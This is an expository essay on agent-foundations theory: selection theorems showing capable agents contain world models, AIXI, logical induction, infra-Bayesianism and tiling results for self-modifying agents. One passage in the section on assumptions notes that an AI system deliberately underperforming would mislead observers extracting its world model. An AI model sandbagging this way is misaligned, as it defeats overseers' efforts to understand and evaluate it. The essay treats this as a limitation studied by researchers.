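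Experimenters tested models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and most fell short of full goal-directedness. The scores were fairly consistent across tasks, and prompts meant to motivate the models made only a moderate difference. Because the experimenters supplied the goal, the triviality problem didn't arise, but the results also can't show whether a model has goals of its own.

### Naming something the definition excludes

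A simple way to test any definition of a goal is to look for a system that it excludes. For example, someone might call a chatbot goal-directed because some reward function explains its replies. If some reward function would explain any replies the chatbot could give, we learn nothing about the chatbot from the claim.

Describing the same system differently can change whether it meets such a definition, so people should fix the variables and the possible goals before they look at the system's behaviour. They should also name a system that meets the definition, since one that nothing meets is no more useful than one that everything meets.

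## Proving what a capable agent must contain

Selection theorems start from a system's good performance and derive what it must contain, whereas a definition of "goal" sorts systems by how they behave. In *My research agenda in agent foundations*, Altair says informally that a system that succeeds in a wide range of worlds would seem to need a model of which world it is in, and the aim is to prove this. Performance is a useful starting point because people can measure it more easily than they can check axioms about preference.

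### The good regulator theorem

In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem under the title "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator is anything that keeps a system steady, as a thermostat does with a room's temperature. The title suggests that controlling a system well requires knowledge of it.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, argue that the theorem shows much less than the usual reading claims. Under several strong assumptions, it shows that a regulator that makes its environment as predictable as possible must respond to each state in a fixed way. The usual reading treats this fixed rule as a model, but the rule could be to do the same thing in every state. For example, if the water level in a tank stays constant as long as a valve is shut, a valve welded shut regulates the tank perfectly,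 but we can't use it to predict what would happen if the valve opened.

The welded valve succeeds because it has only one task. If an agent faces tasks that require different responses, its pattern of responses contains information about the world. In later theorems, the tasks vary because either the environment or the goal changes.

### Agents that cope with changes in their environment

Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent must have learned a causal model if it keeps making good decisions after many different changes to its environment. They give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has had a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. The doctor can't learn by trying things at random, so they must already know how the treatment, the diseases and the symptoms affect one another.

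The proof works by finding the points at which an agent changes its mind. Suppose an AI system chooses between two treatments and wants to cure as many patients as possible. Treatment B cures 30% of patients. Treatment A works only in patients who have a hidden factor, and we want to know how often it cures them. In a simulation, an experimenter gives the factor to a growing share of patients, tells the system what the share is, and watches which treatment it chooses. If the system switches from B to A when the share reaches 40%, it treats the two as equally good at that point. Writing $p$ for A's cure rate among patients with the factor, we get

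$$0.4 \times p = 0.3, \quad \text{so} \quad p = 0.75$$

This works even if the system is imperfect. If its choices never lead to more than 2 fewer cures per 100 patients than the best choices would, then $0.4p$ must be between 0.28 and 0.32, so the true cure rate is between 70% and 80%.

The same method can reveal what causes what. Suppose that A cures only patients with inflammation, B cures only patients without it, and an infection may or may not cause inflammation. The experimenter infects every simulated patient and then removes any inflammation from a growing share of them. If the system switches from A to B when this share reaches 37.5%, half the patients must still have inflammation. Since 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5, infection leads to inflammation in 80% of patients. Next, the experimenter prevents all infections and adds inflammation to a growing share of patients. If the system switches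 from B to A at 37.5%, then 20% of uninfected patients have inflammation anyway, because 0.375 + 0.625 × 0.2 = 0.5. Infecting patients raises the rate of inflammation from 20% to 80%, so the infection causes inflammation and isn't merely correlated with it.

Richens and Everitt prove that, for almost all decision problems of the kind they study, an agent's best choices under all such changes determine the complete causal diagram of everything that affects the utility, including its probabilities. The exceptions are finely balanced cases, such as a variable that changes how spread out the results are but not their average. If the agent has a small regret, the recovered probabilities have errors at most roughly proportional to that regret, and the recovered diagram may miss weak causal links. Conversely, anyone with a good causal model can use it to choose well after any of these changes.

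The theorem needs strong assumptions. The experimenter must know the agent's utility function, and the agent must cope with changes to every relevant variable in its environment. Its decision also can't affect the environmental variables that determine its utility, which excludes most robots and game-playing systems. Richens and Everitt expect the proof can be extended to those systems.

Data collected without experiments often can't show whether X causes Y or Y causes X. In those cases, therefore, no training method can guarantee good decisions after every change, however much of this data the system gets.

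### Agents that can pursue many goals

*General agents contain world models* keeps the environment fixed and varies the goal. The environment has finitely many states, and the agent can see which state it is in and get from any state to any other. A goal is either a sequence of sub-goals or a choice between several such sequences. Each sub-goal must be reached now, at the next step or eventually. For example, a maintenance robot's goal might be to either repair a machine in a set order of steps or find an engineer and raise the alarm. The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

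The theorem applies to an agent whose chance of achieving any goal up to depth $n$ is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. A world model here is a list of estimates, one for the probability $P$ that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's policy determines an estimate $\hat{P}$ of each probability with

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

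Their algorithm extracts these estimates by offering the agent a series of choices. Suppose a robot sometimes has to push open a door that sticks, and we want to know how often a push works:

1. Give the robot a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways. It can push the door ten times and have it open at most $r$ times, or push it ten times and have it open more than $r$ times. It must commit itself to one of these before it starts.
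2. Repeat this for every $r$ from 0 to 10.
3. Note the value of $r$ at which the robot switches from "more than $r$" to "at most $r$".

If the door opens on 70% of pushes, it has a 65% chance of opening more than six times in ten pushes, but only a 38% chance of opening more than seven times. An ideal robot therefore switches at $r = 7$. Anyone who sees this switch can infer that the door opens on between about 65% and 74% of pushes. More pushes would narrow the range.

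For the same door, the formula guarantees an error of at most 7 percentage points if the agent has a failure rate $\delta$ of 0.1 on goals up to depth 101. Even an agent with a failure rate of 0.9 must encode the probability to within about 2 points if it maintains that rate on goals up to depth 10,001. The guarantee is much weaker for rare events, relative to their probability. If something happens once in a thousand tries, the first agent's error could be nearly five times the probability itself. This is a serious gap for safety, because rare accidents are often what people most want a model to predict.

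Agents that care only about the next step don't need a world model of this kind. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal for every one-step goal while its policy reveals nothing about the size of any transition probability. The agent only has to know which action is most likely to achieve the goal, not how likely it is to succeed.

They tested a simplified version of the algorithm in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and retrained the agents ten times on different data. Agents with more training data could handle deeper goals, and the average error of the extracted model fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, as in the theorem. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so none of them met the theorem's conditions, but the algorithm still recovered fairly accurate models. This is encouraging, although the environment was tiny.

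The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour needs no internal model, because the world is its own best model. Richens and colleagues conclude from their theorem that there is no "model-free" path to general agents, and they see this as a reason to build systems with explicit world models. I think the theorem supports the conclusion better than it supports the recommendation. It applies however an agent was trained, so it doesn't show whether training without an explicit model is a good way to acquire the same information.

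### Random choices and hidden states

The original proof covers only agents that never choose at random and can see everything. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both restrictions. For agents that choose at random, the proof requires a failure rate below 1/2, because a robot that tossed a coin between the two options would always achieve at least half the best possible success rate, yet its choices would reveal nothing. The estimates are also less precise. With 20 trials, a true probability of 35% and a failure rate of 0.2, the method could return 25%, 30% or 35%.

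Cifuentes also proves that the result holds when the agent can't see which state it is in, even if all the states look identical. This is because the theorem's goals concern the true states and have no time limit, so an agent can wander at random until it has made enough attempts. The only decision that matters is the first one, when the agent commits to the likelier option, which requires knowing the probability. If the goals concerned only what the agent observes, an agent in a world where everything looked the same could be optimal without knowing anything about the true states. Cifuentes suggests that a penalty for slowness might also break the result. The extension therefore depends on a somewhat artificial kind of goal, which an agent can achieve without ever knowing it has.

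A further improvement is that much simpler goals are enough. For example, the robot could bet either that the door jams on the first push or that it opens on each of the first $s$ pushes. The same door has a 30% chance of jamming, a 34% chance of opening three times in a row, and a 24% chance of opening four times in a row. The robot will bet on three openings but not on four, and from those two choices we can infer that the chance of a jam is between about 28% and 32%.

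### Average performance, memory and modularity

Few real systems are competent at every goal in a large family. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, assumes only that an agent has low regret on average, and allows it to choose at random. This weaker assumption helps explain why the algorithm worked on agents that failed completely at some goals. The conclusion is also weaker. It limits only the average error in the recovered model, so some individual probabilities could be badly wrong.

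The proofs treat predictions as bets. Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening, and an agent bets against it 10% of the time. Its chance of winning is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, which is 7.5% below the best possible 0.8. So an agent that falls short by no more than 7.5% must bet on the event at least 90% of the time. Bets on events that are close to 50–50 provide little information, since choosing the less likely outcome barely lowers the chance of winning.

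This leads to a theorem about memory. If the courier robot remembers nothing before today's light, it must respond to green the same way in the town with crossed wires as in the other town. If it bets on whether the bridge is open, and is equally likely to be in either town, it will lose half its bets on average. In general, an agent with low enough regret can't treat two histories as the same if they call for opposite, confident bets.

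Nayebi derives several results from this one. If the tests fall into separate groups, such as questions about bridges and questions about batteries, the agent's memory has to preserve the distinctions that each group needs. Nayebi calls this "informational modularity". The name overstates the theorem, because a single memory without separate parts for bridges and batteries could hold all these distinctions. If the right bet depends on lasting background conditions, the agent has to keep track of those too. Nayebi compares this to the role of emotions in animals, but doesn't claim that such agents have feelings.

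Even when an agent bets perfectly, a simple bet shows only whether the agent considers an event more likely than not. The agent can make the same choice whether it gives the event a 60% or a 90% chance. Experimenters can find the probability the agent assigns by using Savage's method of comparing the bet with lotteries whose odds are known.

Counterfactuals are harder. Suppose two drugs each have a 50% recovery rate. The same patients might recover with either drug, or each patient might recover with only one. The recovery rates are the same either way, so a model that predicts them perfectly still couldn't determine whether a patient who died on one drug would have survived on the other.

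### Whether the assumptions hold

*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines the assumption of wide competence. It proves that if a non-optimal agent's choices depend only on its goal and the current state, its failure rate will exceed any fixed limit below 1 on some sufficiently deep goal. For example, an agent that does 99% as well as possible on each of a series of independent sub-goals does about 37% as well as possible on 100 of them in a row, and less than 1% as well on 500. This is consistent with the theorem of Richens and colleagues, which concerns goals up to a fixed depth, but it makes the agent with a failure rate of 0.9 at depth 10,001 look less realistic.

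Lu and colleagues instead check an agent's model one transition at a time, using goals whose best possible success rate depends only on that transition. For suitable agents, this gives much tighter guarantees. In an environment with 20 states, their limit on the error was 0.67 percentage points at depth 100, compared with 5.31 for the earlier theorem. In a maze with 625 cells, the agent reliably fetched a key and opened a door when they placed these at transitions that had passed the check, but it often got stuck in loops when they placed a pen and paper at transitions that had failed. These agents planned with explicit models, so the experiment shows that the check can separate reliable parts of a model from unreliable ones. It doesn't test whether agents built without an explicit model have an implicit one.

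However, this check requires the true probability or a good estimate of it. The original algorithm doesn't take the true probabilities as input, but its guarantee depends on the agent's competence, which we define relative to the best possible policy. In an environment that nobody understands, it is hard to know what the best policy would achieve. We can't rely on a high success rate to establish competence either, because near the switching point even an ideal robot succeeds only slightly more than half the time. This weakens one of the main hopes for these theorems, that people could extract models of environments that AI systems understand better than we do.

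If we wrongly assume that an agent is competent, we may recover a false model from its behaviour. Lu and colleagues prove that when an agent does badly on a set of goals, we can construct a different world in which the same behaviour would count as good. For example, if a robot keeps pushing a jammed door, an observer who assumes the robot is competent will conclude that the door usually opens.

The theorems also assume that we know what the agent is trying to do. In the medical example, suppose the system counts each use of treatment A as a loss of 0.06 of a cure because of its side effects. Switching at 40% then implies that $0.4p - 0.06 = 0.3$, so the cure rate is 90%, not 75%. A system that deliberately underperformed would also mislead us. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone can't reveal both a goal and a model.

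### Whether the model is inside the agent

If all these assumptions hold, the theorems show that we can recover a model from an agent's policy. As Levine points out, they don't show how the agent represents that model, or whether it does at all. A huge lookup table could meet the conditions, just as it could satisfy the preference axioms. The table would contain enough information to work out how often the door opens, but the extraction algorithm, not the agent, would calculate it.

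A defender can reply that no real system could store such a table. Cifuentes calculates that the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with their depth. Any system of realistic size that handled them all would therefore have to compress the information, and a world model is an efficient way to do so. I find this persuasive for very general agents, but it is an extra argument about size that isn't part of the theorems. The proofs use only a small subset of goals, for which a table might be feasible.

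Evidence about a system's internals has to come from examining them. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a language model to predict legal moves in the board game Othello and found a representation of the board in its internal activations. When they altered this representation, the model's predictions changed to match the altered board, even for positions outside its training data. Experiments like this can show that a network uses a representation, whereas the selection theorems can be applied without access to a system's internals.

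Looking inside an agent may also reveal knowledge that the extraction algorithm misses, because an agent with a good model may plan badly. An agent's beliefs may also differ from the true probabilities. Richens and colleagues show that their algorithm can recover those beliefs if the agent does nearly as well as possible according to its own model, but the result assumes that the agent has a model.

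### Translating between two agents' concepts

In most of these proofs the experimenter chooses the variables, such as "the door is open". An AI system may represent the world using different variables, and a model recovered from it is of little use to people who can't understand them.

Two agents can make the same predictions with different concepts. Suppose both watch a machine that shows red or black each time someone presses a button. One agent thinks the machine contains a biased coin, and initially considers every bias equally likely. The other thinks it contains an urn that starts with one red and one black ball, and that at each press the machine draws a ball and puts it back with another of the same colour. After $k$ reds in $m$ presses, both agents give the next red a probability of $(k+1)/(m+2)$, so no sequence of results could distinguish them.

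However, the two agents' concepts don't translate exactly. After a single red, the urn contains two red balls and one black, but the coin could still have almost any bias. After thousands of presses, the proportion of red balls will be very close to the bias that the first agent infers. Translation therefore requires more than equal predictions, and it may have to be approximate.

Nayebi gives one set of conditions for an exact translation. If two agents have vanishing regret on the same tests, and their memories keep only the distinctions that those tests require, then each agent's memory states are a relabelling of the other's. This result depends heavily on the agents remembering nothing extra, and a real AI system may well remember more than its tests require.

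Levine describes John Wentworth and David Lorell's theory of natural latents as a set of conditions under which two models that make the same predictions must have hidden variables that translate into each other. The result still holds approximately when the conditions are only approximately true, which matters because real models rarely agree perfectly. Sam Eisenstat's work on condensation studies how concepts form out of an agent's predictions. If conditions like Wentworth and Lorell's hold for people and AI systems, we could hope to express an AI system's model in human terms. Where they fail, the AI system might predict the world as well as we do using concepts we can't express.

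## Adapting the ideal to limited agents inside the world

Many theorems about agents compare them with an ideal agent that has unlimited time and memory. The best-known such ideal is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. Researchers now use it mainly as a starting point for asking what has to change when the agent is a real machine in a world larger than itself.

### AIXI and the Legg–Hutter measure

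AIXI's hypotheses are all the environments that a computer program could simulate, and it initially gives more weight to those with shorter programs. It updates these weights by Bayes' rule as it makes observations, and always takes the action with the highest expected utility.

Shane Legg and Hutter used the same ingredients to score the intelligence of any policy $\pi$:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu(\pi)$$

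- $\mu$ is a possible environment, and the sum covers every computable one.
- $V_\mu(\pi)$ is the total reward the policy can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit.

AIXI is the policy with the highest possible score.

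For example, suppose the courier robot doesn't know whether its light works or has crossed wires. Describing the town takes 10 bits if the light works and 12 if the wires are crossed (real descriptions would be much longer). If these are the only hypotheses, the working light has four times the weight, so its probability is 0.8. Following the light on the first day has an expected utility of 0.8 × 9.2 + 0.2 × 4.8 = 8.32, compared with 8 for taking the bridge regardless of the light. If the light is green and the bridge turns out to be closed, the robot rules out the working light and does the opposite of what the light indicates from then on.

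As *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* points out, the score depends on the choice of programming language. This matters more here than for Kolmogorov complexity itself, because $K$ is an exponent in the formula, so a few bits can change the weights a lot. If another language describes the town with crossed wires in 8 bits instead of 12, the probabilities swap, and "do the opposite" scores 8.32 while "follow the light" scores only 5.68. The measure also assumes that the agent observes the reward, so it doesn't cover agents that care about things they can't see, such as how many people have malaria.

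### Where the ideal fails

No program can compute AIXI, for reasons closely related to Turing's proof about machines that print digits for ever. Limiting the running time of the hypotheses makes the agent computable, but it is usually still far too slow to build. Fast algorithms exist for worlds with few states, but they require every mistake to be reversible, usually don't favour simple hypotheses, and can't express sophisticated models of the world. Without reversibility, even approximating the best policy is NP-hard, so a fast method would also solve a large family of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

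AIXI also does well only on average over its weighted collection of worlds, but we live in a single world. Kosoy therefore wants guarantees that hold in every environment an agent considers possible. These are usually regret bounds, which limit how fast an agent's total regret can grow. Kosoy takes human abilities as a hint that such guarantees exist, since evolution selected humans for tasks like gathering berries and escaping lions, yet they can also design rockets.

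Irreversible mistakes, or "traps", rule out any useful regret bound. An agent might have to choose between two doors that lock behind it. One leads to a room with a reward of 1 a day for ever and the other to a room with no reward, and the agent does not know which is which. Over 1,000 days, an agent that picks the left door has a regret of 1,000 in one of the two possible worlds. An agent that tosses a coin has an expected regret of 500 in both. The courier robot could limit its total regret to 4.4 because it could learn from a bad first day, but an agent in the wrong room cannot leave.

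Removing the traps doesn't guarantee that an agent will learn quickly. Suppose a terminal pays a reward when the agent enters the right 20-bit password, and lets it start again after a wrong one. There are 1,048,576 possible passwords, and on average the agent must try about half of them, even though it has only 20 bits to learn and is never more than about 20 steps from success. So no regret bound can grow only modestly with how much there is to learn and how far apart the states are.

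A more basic problem, which learning theorists call nonrealizability, is that the true world usually isn't among an agent's hypotheses. A practical agent can only use hypotheses it can compute with, and the world contains other agents and computers at least as complicated as the agent. AIXI has the same problem, because its hypotheses are all computable and a world containing another AIXI isn't.

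Bayes' rule can then make an agent confident and wrong. Suppose the robot has no light and considers only two hypotheses, that the bridge is open on 30% of days or on 80%. It is in fact open on 58% of days. If the robot sees it open on 58 of the first 100 days, the evidence favours the 80% hypothesis by about 70 to 1, and after 1,000 days at the same rate by more than a billion billion to one. The robot expects to earn 8 a day from the bridge but earns 5.8 on average, less than the 6 it could have earned from the ferry.

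Finally, AIXI is outside its world and describes everything in terms of its own inputs and outputs. Infra-Bayesian physicalism is meant to solve this problem.

### Reflective oracles

If two agents try to predict each other by simulation, each must simulate the other simulating it, and neither simulation ever finishes. Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benja Fallenstein addressed this problem with reflective oracles, imaginary devices that answer questions about what a program will output, even if the program itself consults the oracle. Because the oracle can answer at random, it avoids paradoxes. For example, if a program asks what it will output and then does the opposite, the oracle answers "0" or "1" with equal probability. The program then also outputs each value half the time, so the oracle's probabilities are correct.

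This allows idealised agents to have accurate beliefs about one another, but Kosoy objects that there are many reflective oracles and all the agents must use the same one. For example, drivers might all keep left under one oracle and all keep right under another. Each oracle is consistent, but two drivers approaching each other on a narrow road will crash if they use different ones. So the solution assumes that someone coordinated the agents' designs beforehand.

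*Seeking Collaborators*, a project description by the researcher Abram Demski, raises another objection. A reflective oracle lets a program look ahead to the result of any computation, including its own, which doesn't seem feasible in our universe. The oracle also makes trust too easy, since anyone can trust an agent whose every action they can foresee.

### Logical induction

The clearest success in turning a condition into an algorithm is logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Andrew Critch, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor published in 2016. It concerns uncertainty about facts that follow from what an agent already knows, such as whether the trillionth digit of π is a 7. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow for this uncertainty, because it requires every logical truth to have probability 1 from the start.

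The usual Dutch book argument for the laws of probability has the same limitation. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) explains that the argument assumes the bookmaker knows exactly as much as the agent. But the bookmaker also works out every logical consequence of that knowledge, which no real agent can do. Logical induction requires only that the agent not be easy to exploit.

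The agent's beliefs are prices in an imaginary market. Each mathematical sentence is a stock that pays $1 if the sentence is true, so a price of 10 cents means a probability of 10%. Every day the agent sets new prices, while a separate, slow process proves more theorems. The prices must be such that, in Levine's words, "no polynomial-time trader with bounded risk can make unbounded profit". A polynomial-time trader is roughly a program that runs reasonably fast.

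Suppose the market keeps pricing "this digit of π is a 7" at 30 cents for digits that nobody has calculated yet. If one digit in ten is a 7, a trader who sells these stocks makes 20 cents on each, on average. By waiting for old bets to settle before making new ones, the trader can keep its risk below $10 and still make unlimited profit. The condition forbids this, so the price has to approach 10 cents, unless some fast program can predict the digits better.

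The algorithm meets the condition by predicting what the traders would do and setting prices that give them nothing to gain:

1. List all the efficient traders, and include one more of them each day.
2. Stop each trader before its losses exceed a fixed budget, and scale down the later ones so that their combined losses have a limit.
3. Add up everyone's orders to form one big trader, whose orders depend on the prices.
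4. Find prices at which the big trader can't gain, whatever turns out to be true.

Step 4 is always possible, up to an arbitrarily small rounding error, because traders have to change their orders gradually as prices change. For a single stock, suppose the big trader buys $10 - 40p$ shares at price $p$, where a negative number means selling. At 25 cents it trades nothing, so it can't gain. If a different big trader would still buy at $1, the price is set to $1, and it can't profit because a share pays at most $1. With many stocks, a fixed-point theorem shows that suitable prices exist. If any one trader could make unlimited profit, the big trader would too, since the others' losses are limited. But the big trader never gains more than a small fixed amount, so no trader can make unlimited profit.

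Garrabrant and his co-authors proved many other properties from this one condition, generally by showing that an efficient trader could exploit prices that lacked them. For example, the price of every sentence settles over time, and the final prices obey the laws of probability. The market also learns patterns before it has proofs. If a fast program lists one theorem a day, the prices of those theorems on the days they appear approach $1, even if their proofs are enormously long. The market can handle sentences about its own prices, such as "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents". A price clearly below 50 cents would make the sentence true and worth buying, and a price clearly above 50 cents would make it false and worth selling, so the price approaches 50 cents.

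The algorithm is far too slow for any real use, because it has to simulate a growing list of traders and search for balancing prices by brute force. Its guarantees also apply only in the long run. We could replace the first million days of prices with nonsense and the market would still meet the condition, because no trader can make unlimited profit in a limited time. Logical induction is therefore more like Turing's definition of computation than like a design for a machine. It gives an exact meaning to reasonable belief with limited computing power and proves that such beliefs are possible, but it doesn't tell an agent how to act.

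### Choosing by the worst case

Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed since 2020, deals with how an agent should act when the true world isn't among its hypotheses. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and the agent judges an option by its expected utility under the worst distribution in the set.

For example, suppose a bet pays 1 with an unknown probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and a safe option always pays 0.4. The bet's expected payoff is 0.3 in the worst case, so an infra-Bayesian agent takes the safe option. A Bayesian agent that considers every probability in the range equally likely values the bet at 0.5 and takes it.

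The worst cases for utility and regret differ. An agent that takes the safe option misses out on 0.3 if the true probability is 0.7, while one that takes the bet can lose at most 0.1 compared with the safe option. Someone who wanted to limit regret would therefore take the bet too. The infra-Bayesian rule suits people who care more about a guaranteed minimum than about missed opportunities.

Using sets allows a hypothesis to be true without describing the whole world. For example, a hypothesis can state that a bridge is open on at least 80% of Mondays without specifying what happens on other days or why the bridge closes. An infra-Bayesian agent can have a prior over many partial hypotheses like this and learn which of them to rely on. If one is true, we want the agent to eventually do at least as well as that hypothesis guarantees, even without being given a full model of the world.

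Learning from observations takes care, because worst-case reasoning can make an agent abandon its own plans. Suppose an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. If a ball drawn from the urn is yellow, the agent wins $1. Otherwise, the agent learns only that the ball isn't yellow, and can win $1 by guessing correctly whether it is red or black.

Before the draw, planning to bet on black is better. It wins on all 60 of the other balls, whatever their colours, so it guarantees a 2/3 chance of winning. Planning to bet on red guarantees only 1/3, because all 60 might be black. But an agent that simply updates each distribution by Bayes' rule will switch to red when it hears "not yellow", because the chance of red is then at least 1/3, while the chance of black could be zero.

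Infra-Bayesian updating prevents this by keeping a record of what the agent would have won in the cases it has now ruled out. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, represent each element of a hypothesis by a probability distribution $\mu$, a scale $\lambda$ and an offset $b$. Its value for a payoff $f$ is

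$$\lambda\, \mathbb{E}_\mu[f] + b$$

When an observation rules out some possibilities, their expected payoff moves into $b$. In the urn, black can't win under the distribution with no black balls, but the offset there is 2/3 because the agent would have won on 60 yellow balls. Every distribution now gives black a total of 2/3, while red could still give as little as 1/3, so the agent sticks to black. Like Thornley's rule about options an agent has already turned down, this solves the problem by letting events that can no longer happen affect the choice, so critics who reject that rule will probably reject this one too.

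### Regret bounds and experiments

Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, study how quickly such an agent can learn. The agent makes repeated decisions, and each time an opponent chooses a distribution from the set, possibly in response to everything that has happened so far. They measure regret against what the true hypothesis guarantees. In the example with the bet, an agent that earns 0.4 each time has no regret if the only true hypothesis is that the bet pays with probability between 0.3 and 0.7, even if it actually pays 70% of the time. This standard is weaker than ordinary regret, which is why an agent can meet it without a complete model.

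A central quantity in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* is the "fuzzy decision-estimation coefficient":

$$\min_{p}\,\max_{\nu}\ \Big\{\, \mathbb{E}\big[\max f^{M} - f^{\overline{M}}(a)\big] \ :\ \mathbb{E}\big[D^2(\overline{M}(a) \to M(a))\big] \le \varepsilon^2 \,\Big\}$$

Here $\overline{M}$ is the agent's current estimate of the world, and $f^M(a)$ is the payoff that model $M$ guarantees for action $a$. The agent chooses a random mix of actions $p$, and an adversary replies with a mix of rival models $\nu$. $D$ measures how easily the agent could tell a rival from its estimate by taking the action. The coefficient is the most the agent could lose because of rivals it can't yet distinguish from its estimate. The adversary can still use a rival with twice the permitted squared distance, but can give it only half the weight, so it contributes half as much regret. The agent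 can learn if the coefficient shrinks fast enough as $\varepsilon$ shrinks.

Appel and Kosoy's upper and lower bounds on regret don't match, but they are close enough to determine which problems are learnable at a power-law rate. For example, if regret grows with the square root of the number of decisions, making a hundred times as many decisions cuts the average regret per decision by a factor of ten. Appel and Kosoy also improved the best known bounds for two standard types of problem. They didn't address how much computing the agent needs, so a problem that is learnable in this sense may still require too much computing to learn in practice.

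Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent, for problems in which the agent's actions don't change its situation. When they gave it ordinary probabilities, it exactly matched a Bayesian agent. In their first test of worst-case reasoning, one option gave a reward with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the other with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second. It beat Bayesian agents that were certain of one extreme case, but Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with an even prior would have made the same choice. The test therefore shows only that a Bayesian agent can do badly with a bad prior.

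The second experiment is more informative. The agent chooses between two options that give a reward of 1 with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and it has to learn which is which. In a "risky" world, the option that gives the reward more often also has a small chance of a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent does not assign a probability to being in a risky world and prepares for the worst case.

| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
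|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian that expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian that expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian that expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

So the infra-Bayesian agent does much better than a Bayesian agent with a badly wrong prior, no better than one with a correct prior, and much worse if the world is almost certainly safe. The Bayesian agent's prior has to be very wrong for the infra-Bayesian agent to have this advantage. The figures are consistent with a 1% chance of catastrophe each time in a risky world, for an average loss of 10. Once a Bayesian agent knows which option has the higher reward, it gains 0.4 by choosing it in a safe world, so it will refuse that option if it thinks the chance of a risky world is above about 4%. This kind of caution is worthwhile when a designer can't rule out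 a catastrophe and can't sensibly estimate its probability.

The agent also did well on Newcomb's problem, where a predictor puts money in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave a second box behind. But the agent knew the predictor's accuracy and all the payoffs, so it had nothing to learn. Its regret in the worst-case tests still grows linearly with time. Aryal and colleagues leave problems with many steps and large sets of hypotheses to future work.

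### Why proofs don't produce self-trust

A capable agent may be able to rewrite its own program or build a successor, so its designers need to know whether its good properties will last. Researchers call a set of properties "tiling" if an agent that has them isn't motivated to change them. The name comes from the way such properties repeat through time, like tiles on a floor.

In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied how an agent that reasons by proof could trust a successor it builds. Suppose a program acts only when it has proved that the action is safe, and one possible action is to build a faster successor that follows the same rule. The program can't check the successor's actions in advance, because the successor is meant to find actions that the program hasn't considered. The program could justify building the successor if it could show that the successor will act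 only on a proof of safety, and that whatever the successor proves is true.

Löb's theorem blocks the last step. According to the theorem, if a system of arithmetic proves "if $P$ is provable in this system, then $P$ is true", it already proves $P$. We can derive this from Gödel's result that no consistent system of this kind proves its own consistency:

1. Suppose the system proves "if $P$ is provable, then $P$".
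2. Add the assumption that $P$ is false. The enlarged system now proves that $P$ isn't provable in the original system.
3. If the original system can't prove $P$, adding "$P$ is false" can't cause a contradiction. So the enlarged system has proved its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's theorem, the enlarged system must be inconsistent. Assuming that $P$ is false therefore leads to a contradiction, which means the original system proves $P$.

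If the program could prove, for every action, that "if I can prove this is safe, it is safe", it could prove every action safe, including disastrous ones. It can build a successor that uses weaker axioms, because it may be able to prove those reliable. But that successor could verify only a still weaker one, so each generation could prove less than the one before.

Löb's theorem can also help agents cooperate. Levine describes a program called FairBot that plays the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. FairBot reads its opponent's code and cooperates if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate even though each one's choice depends on the other's. Their proof system can prove that if there is a proof that both cooperate, they will find it and cooperate. By Löb's theorem, it can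 then prove that both cooperate, so they do. This self-fulfilling proof is useful because the players want to make the statement true, whereas an agent checking its successor's safety needs a statement that is true for independent reasons.

### Trust based on expected utility

Stuart Armstrong noticed in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. Demski and colleagues use this fact to prove tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility, though they describe them as mathematical sketches. In their terms, an agent trusts its later self if it doesn't prefer to modify that later self.

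Some ways of making decisions fail this test. In one example, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, an agent that would pay expects to gain 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 = $45. After seeing heads, paying only loses the agent $10, so an agent that considers only its present situation will refuse. If it knew this before the toss, it would want to rewrite itself into an agent that pays.

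Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, avoids the conflict. The agent does whatever it would have wanted to commit to before observing anything, so it pays. In one version, it chooses its entire policy at once. Demski and colleagues prove that such an agent never strictly prefers a policy that involves modifying itself, provided that only its outward behaviour affects its utility. This follows because any behaviour the agent could reach by self-modification is already available as an ordinary policy. They consider this unsatisfying, since an agent that has planned everything in advance doesn't need to trust anyone.

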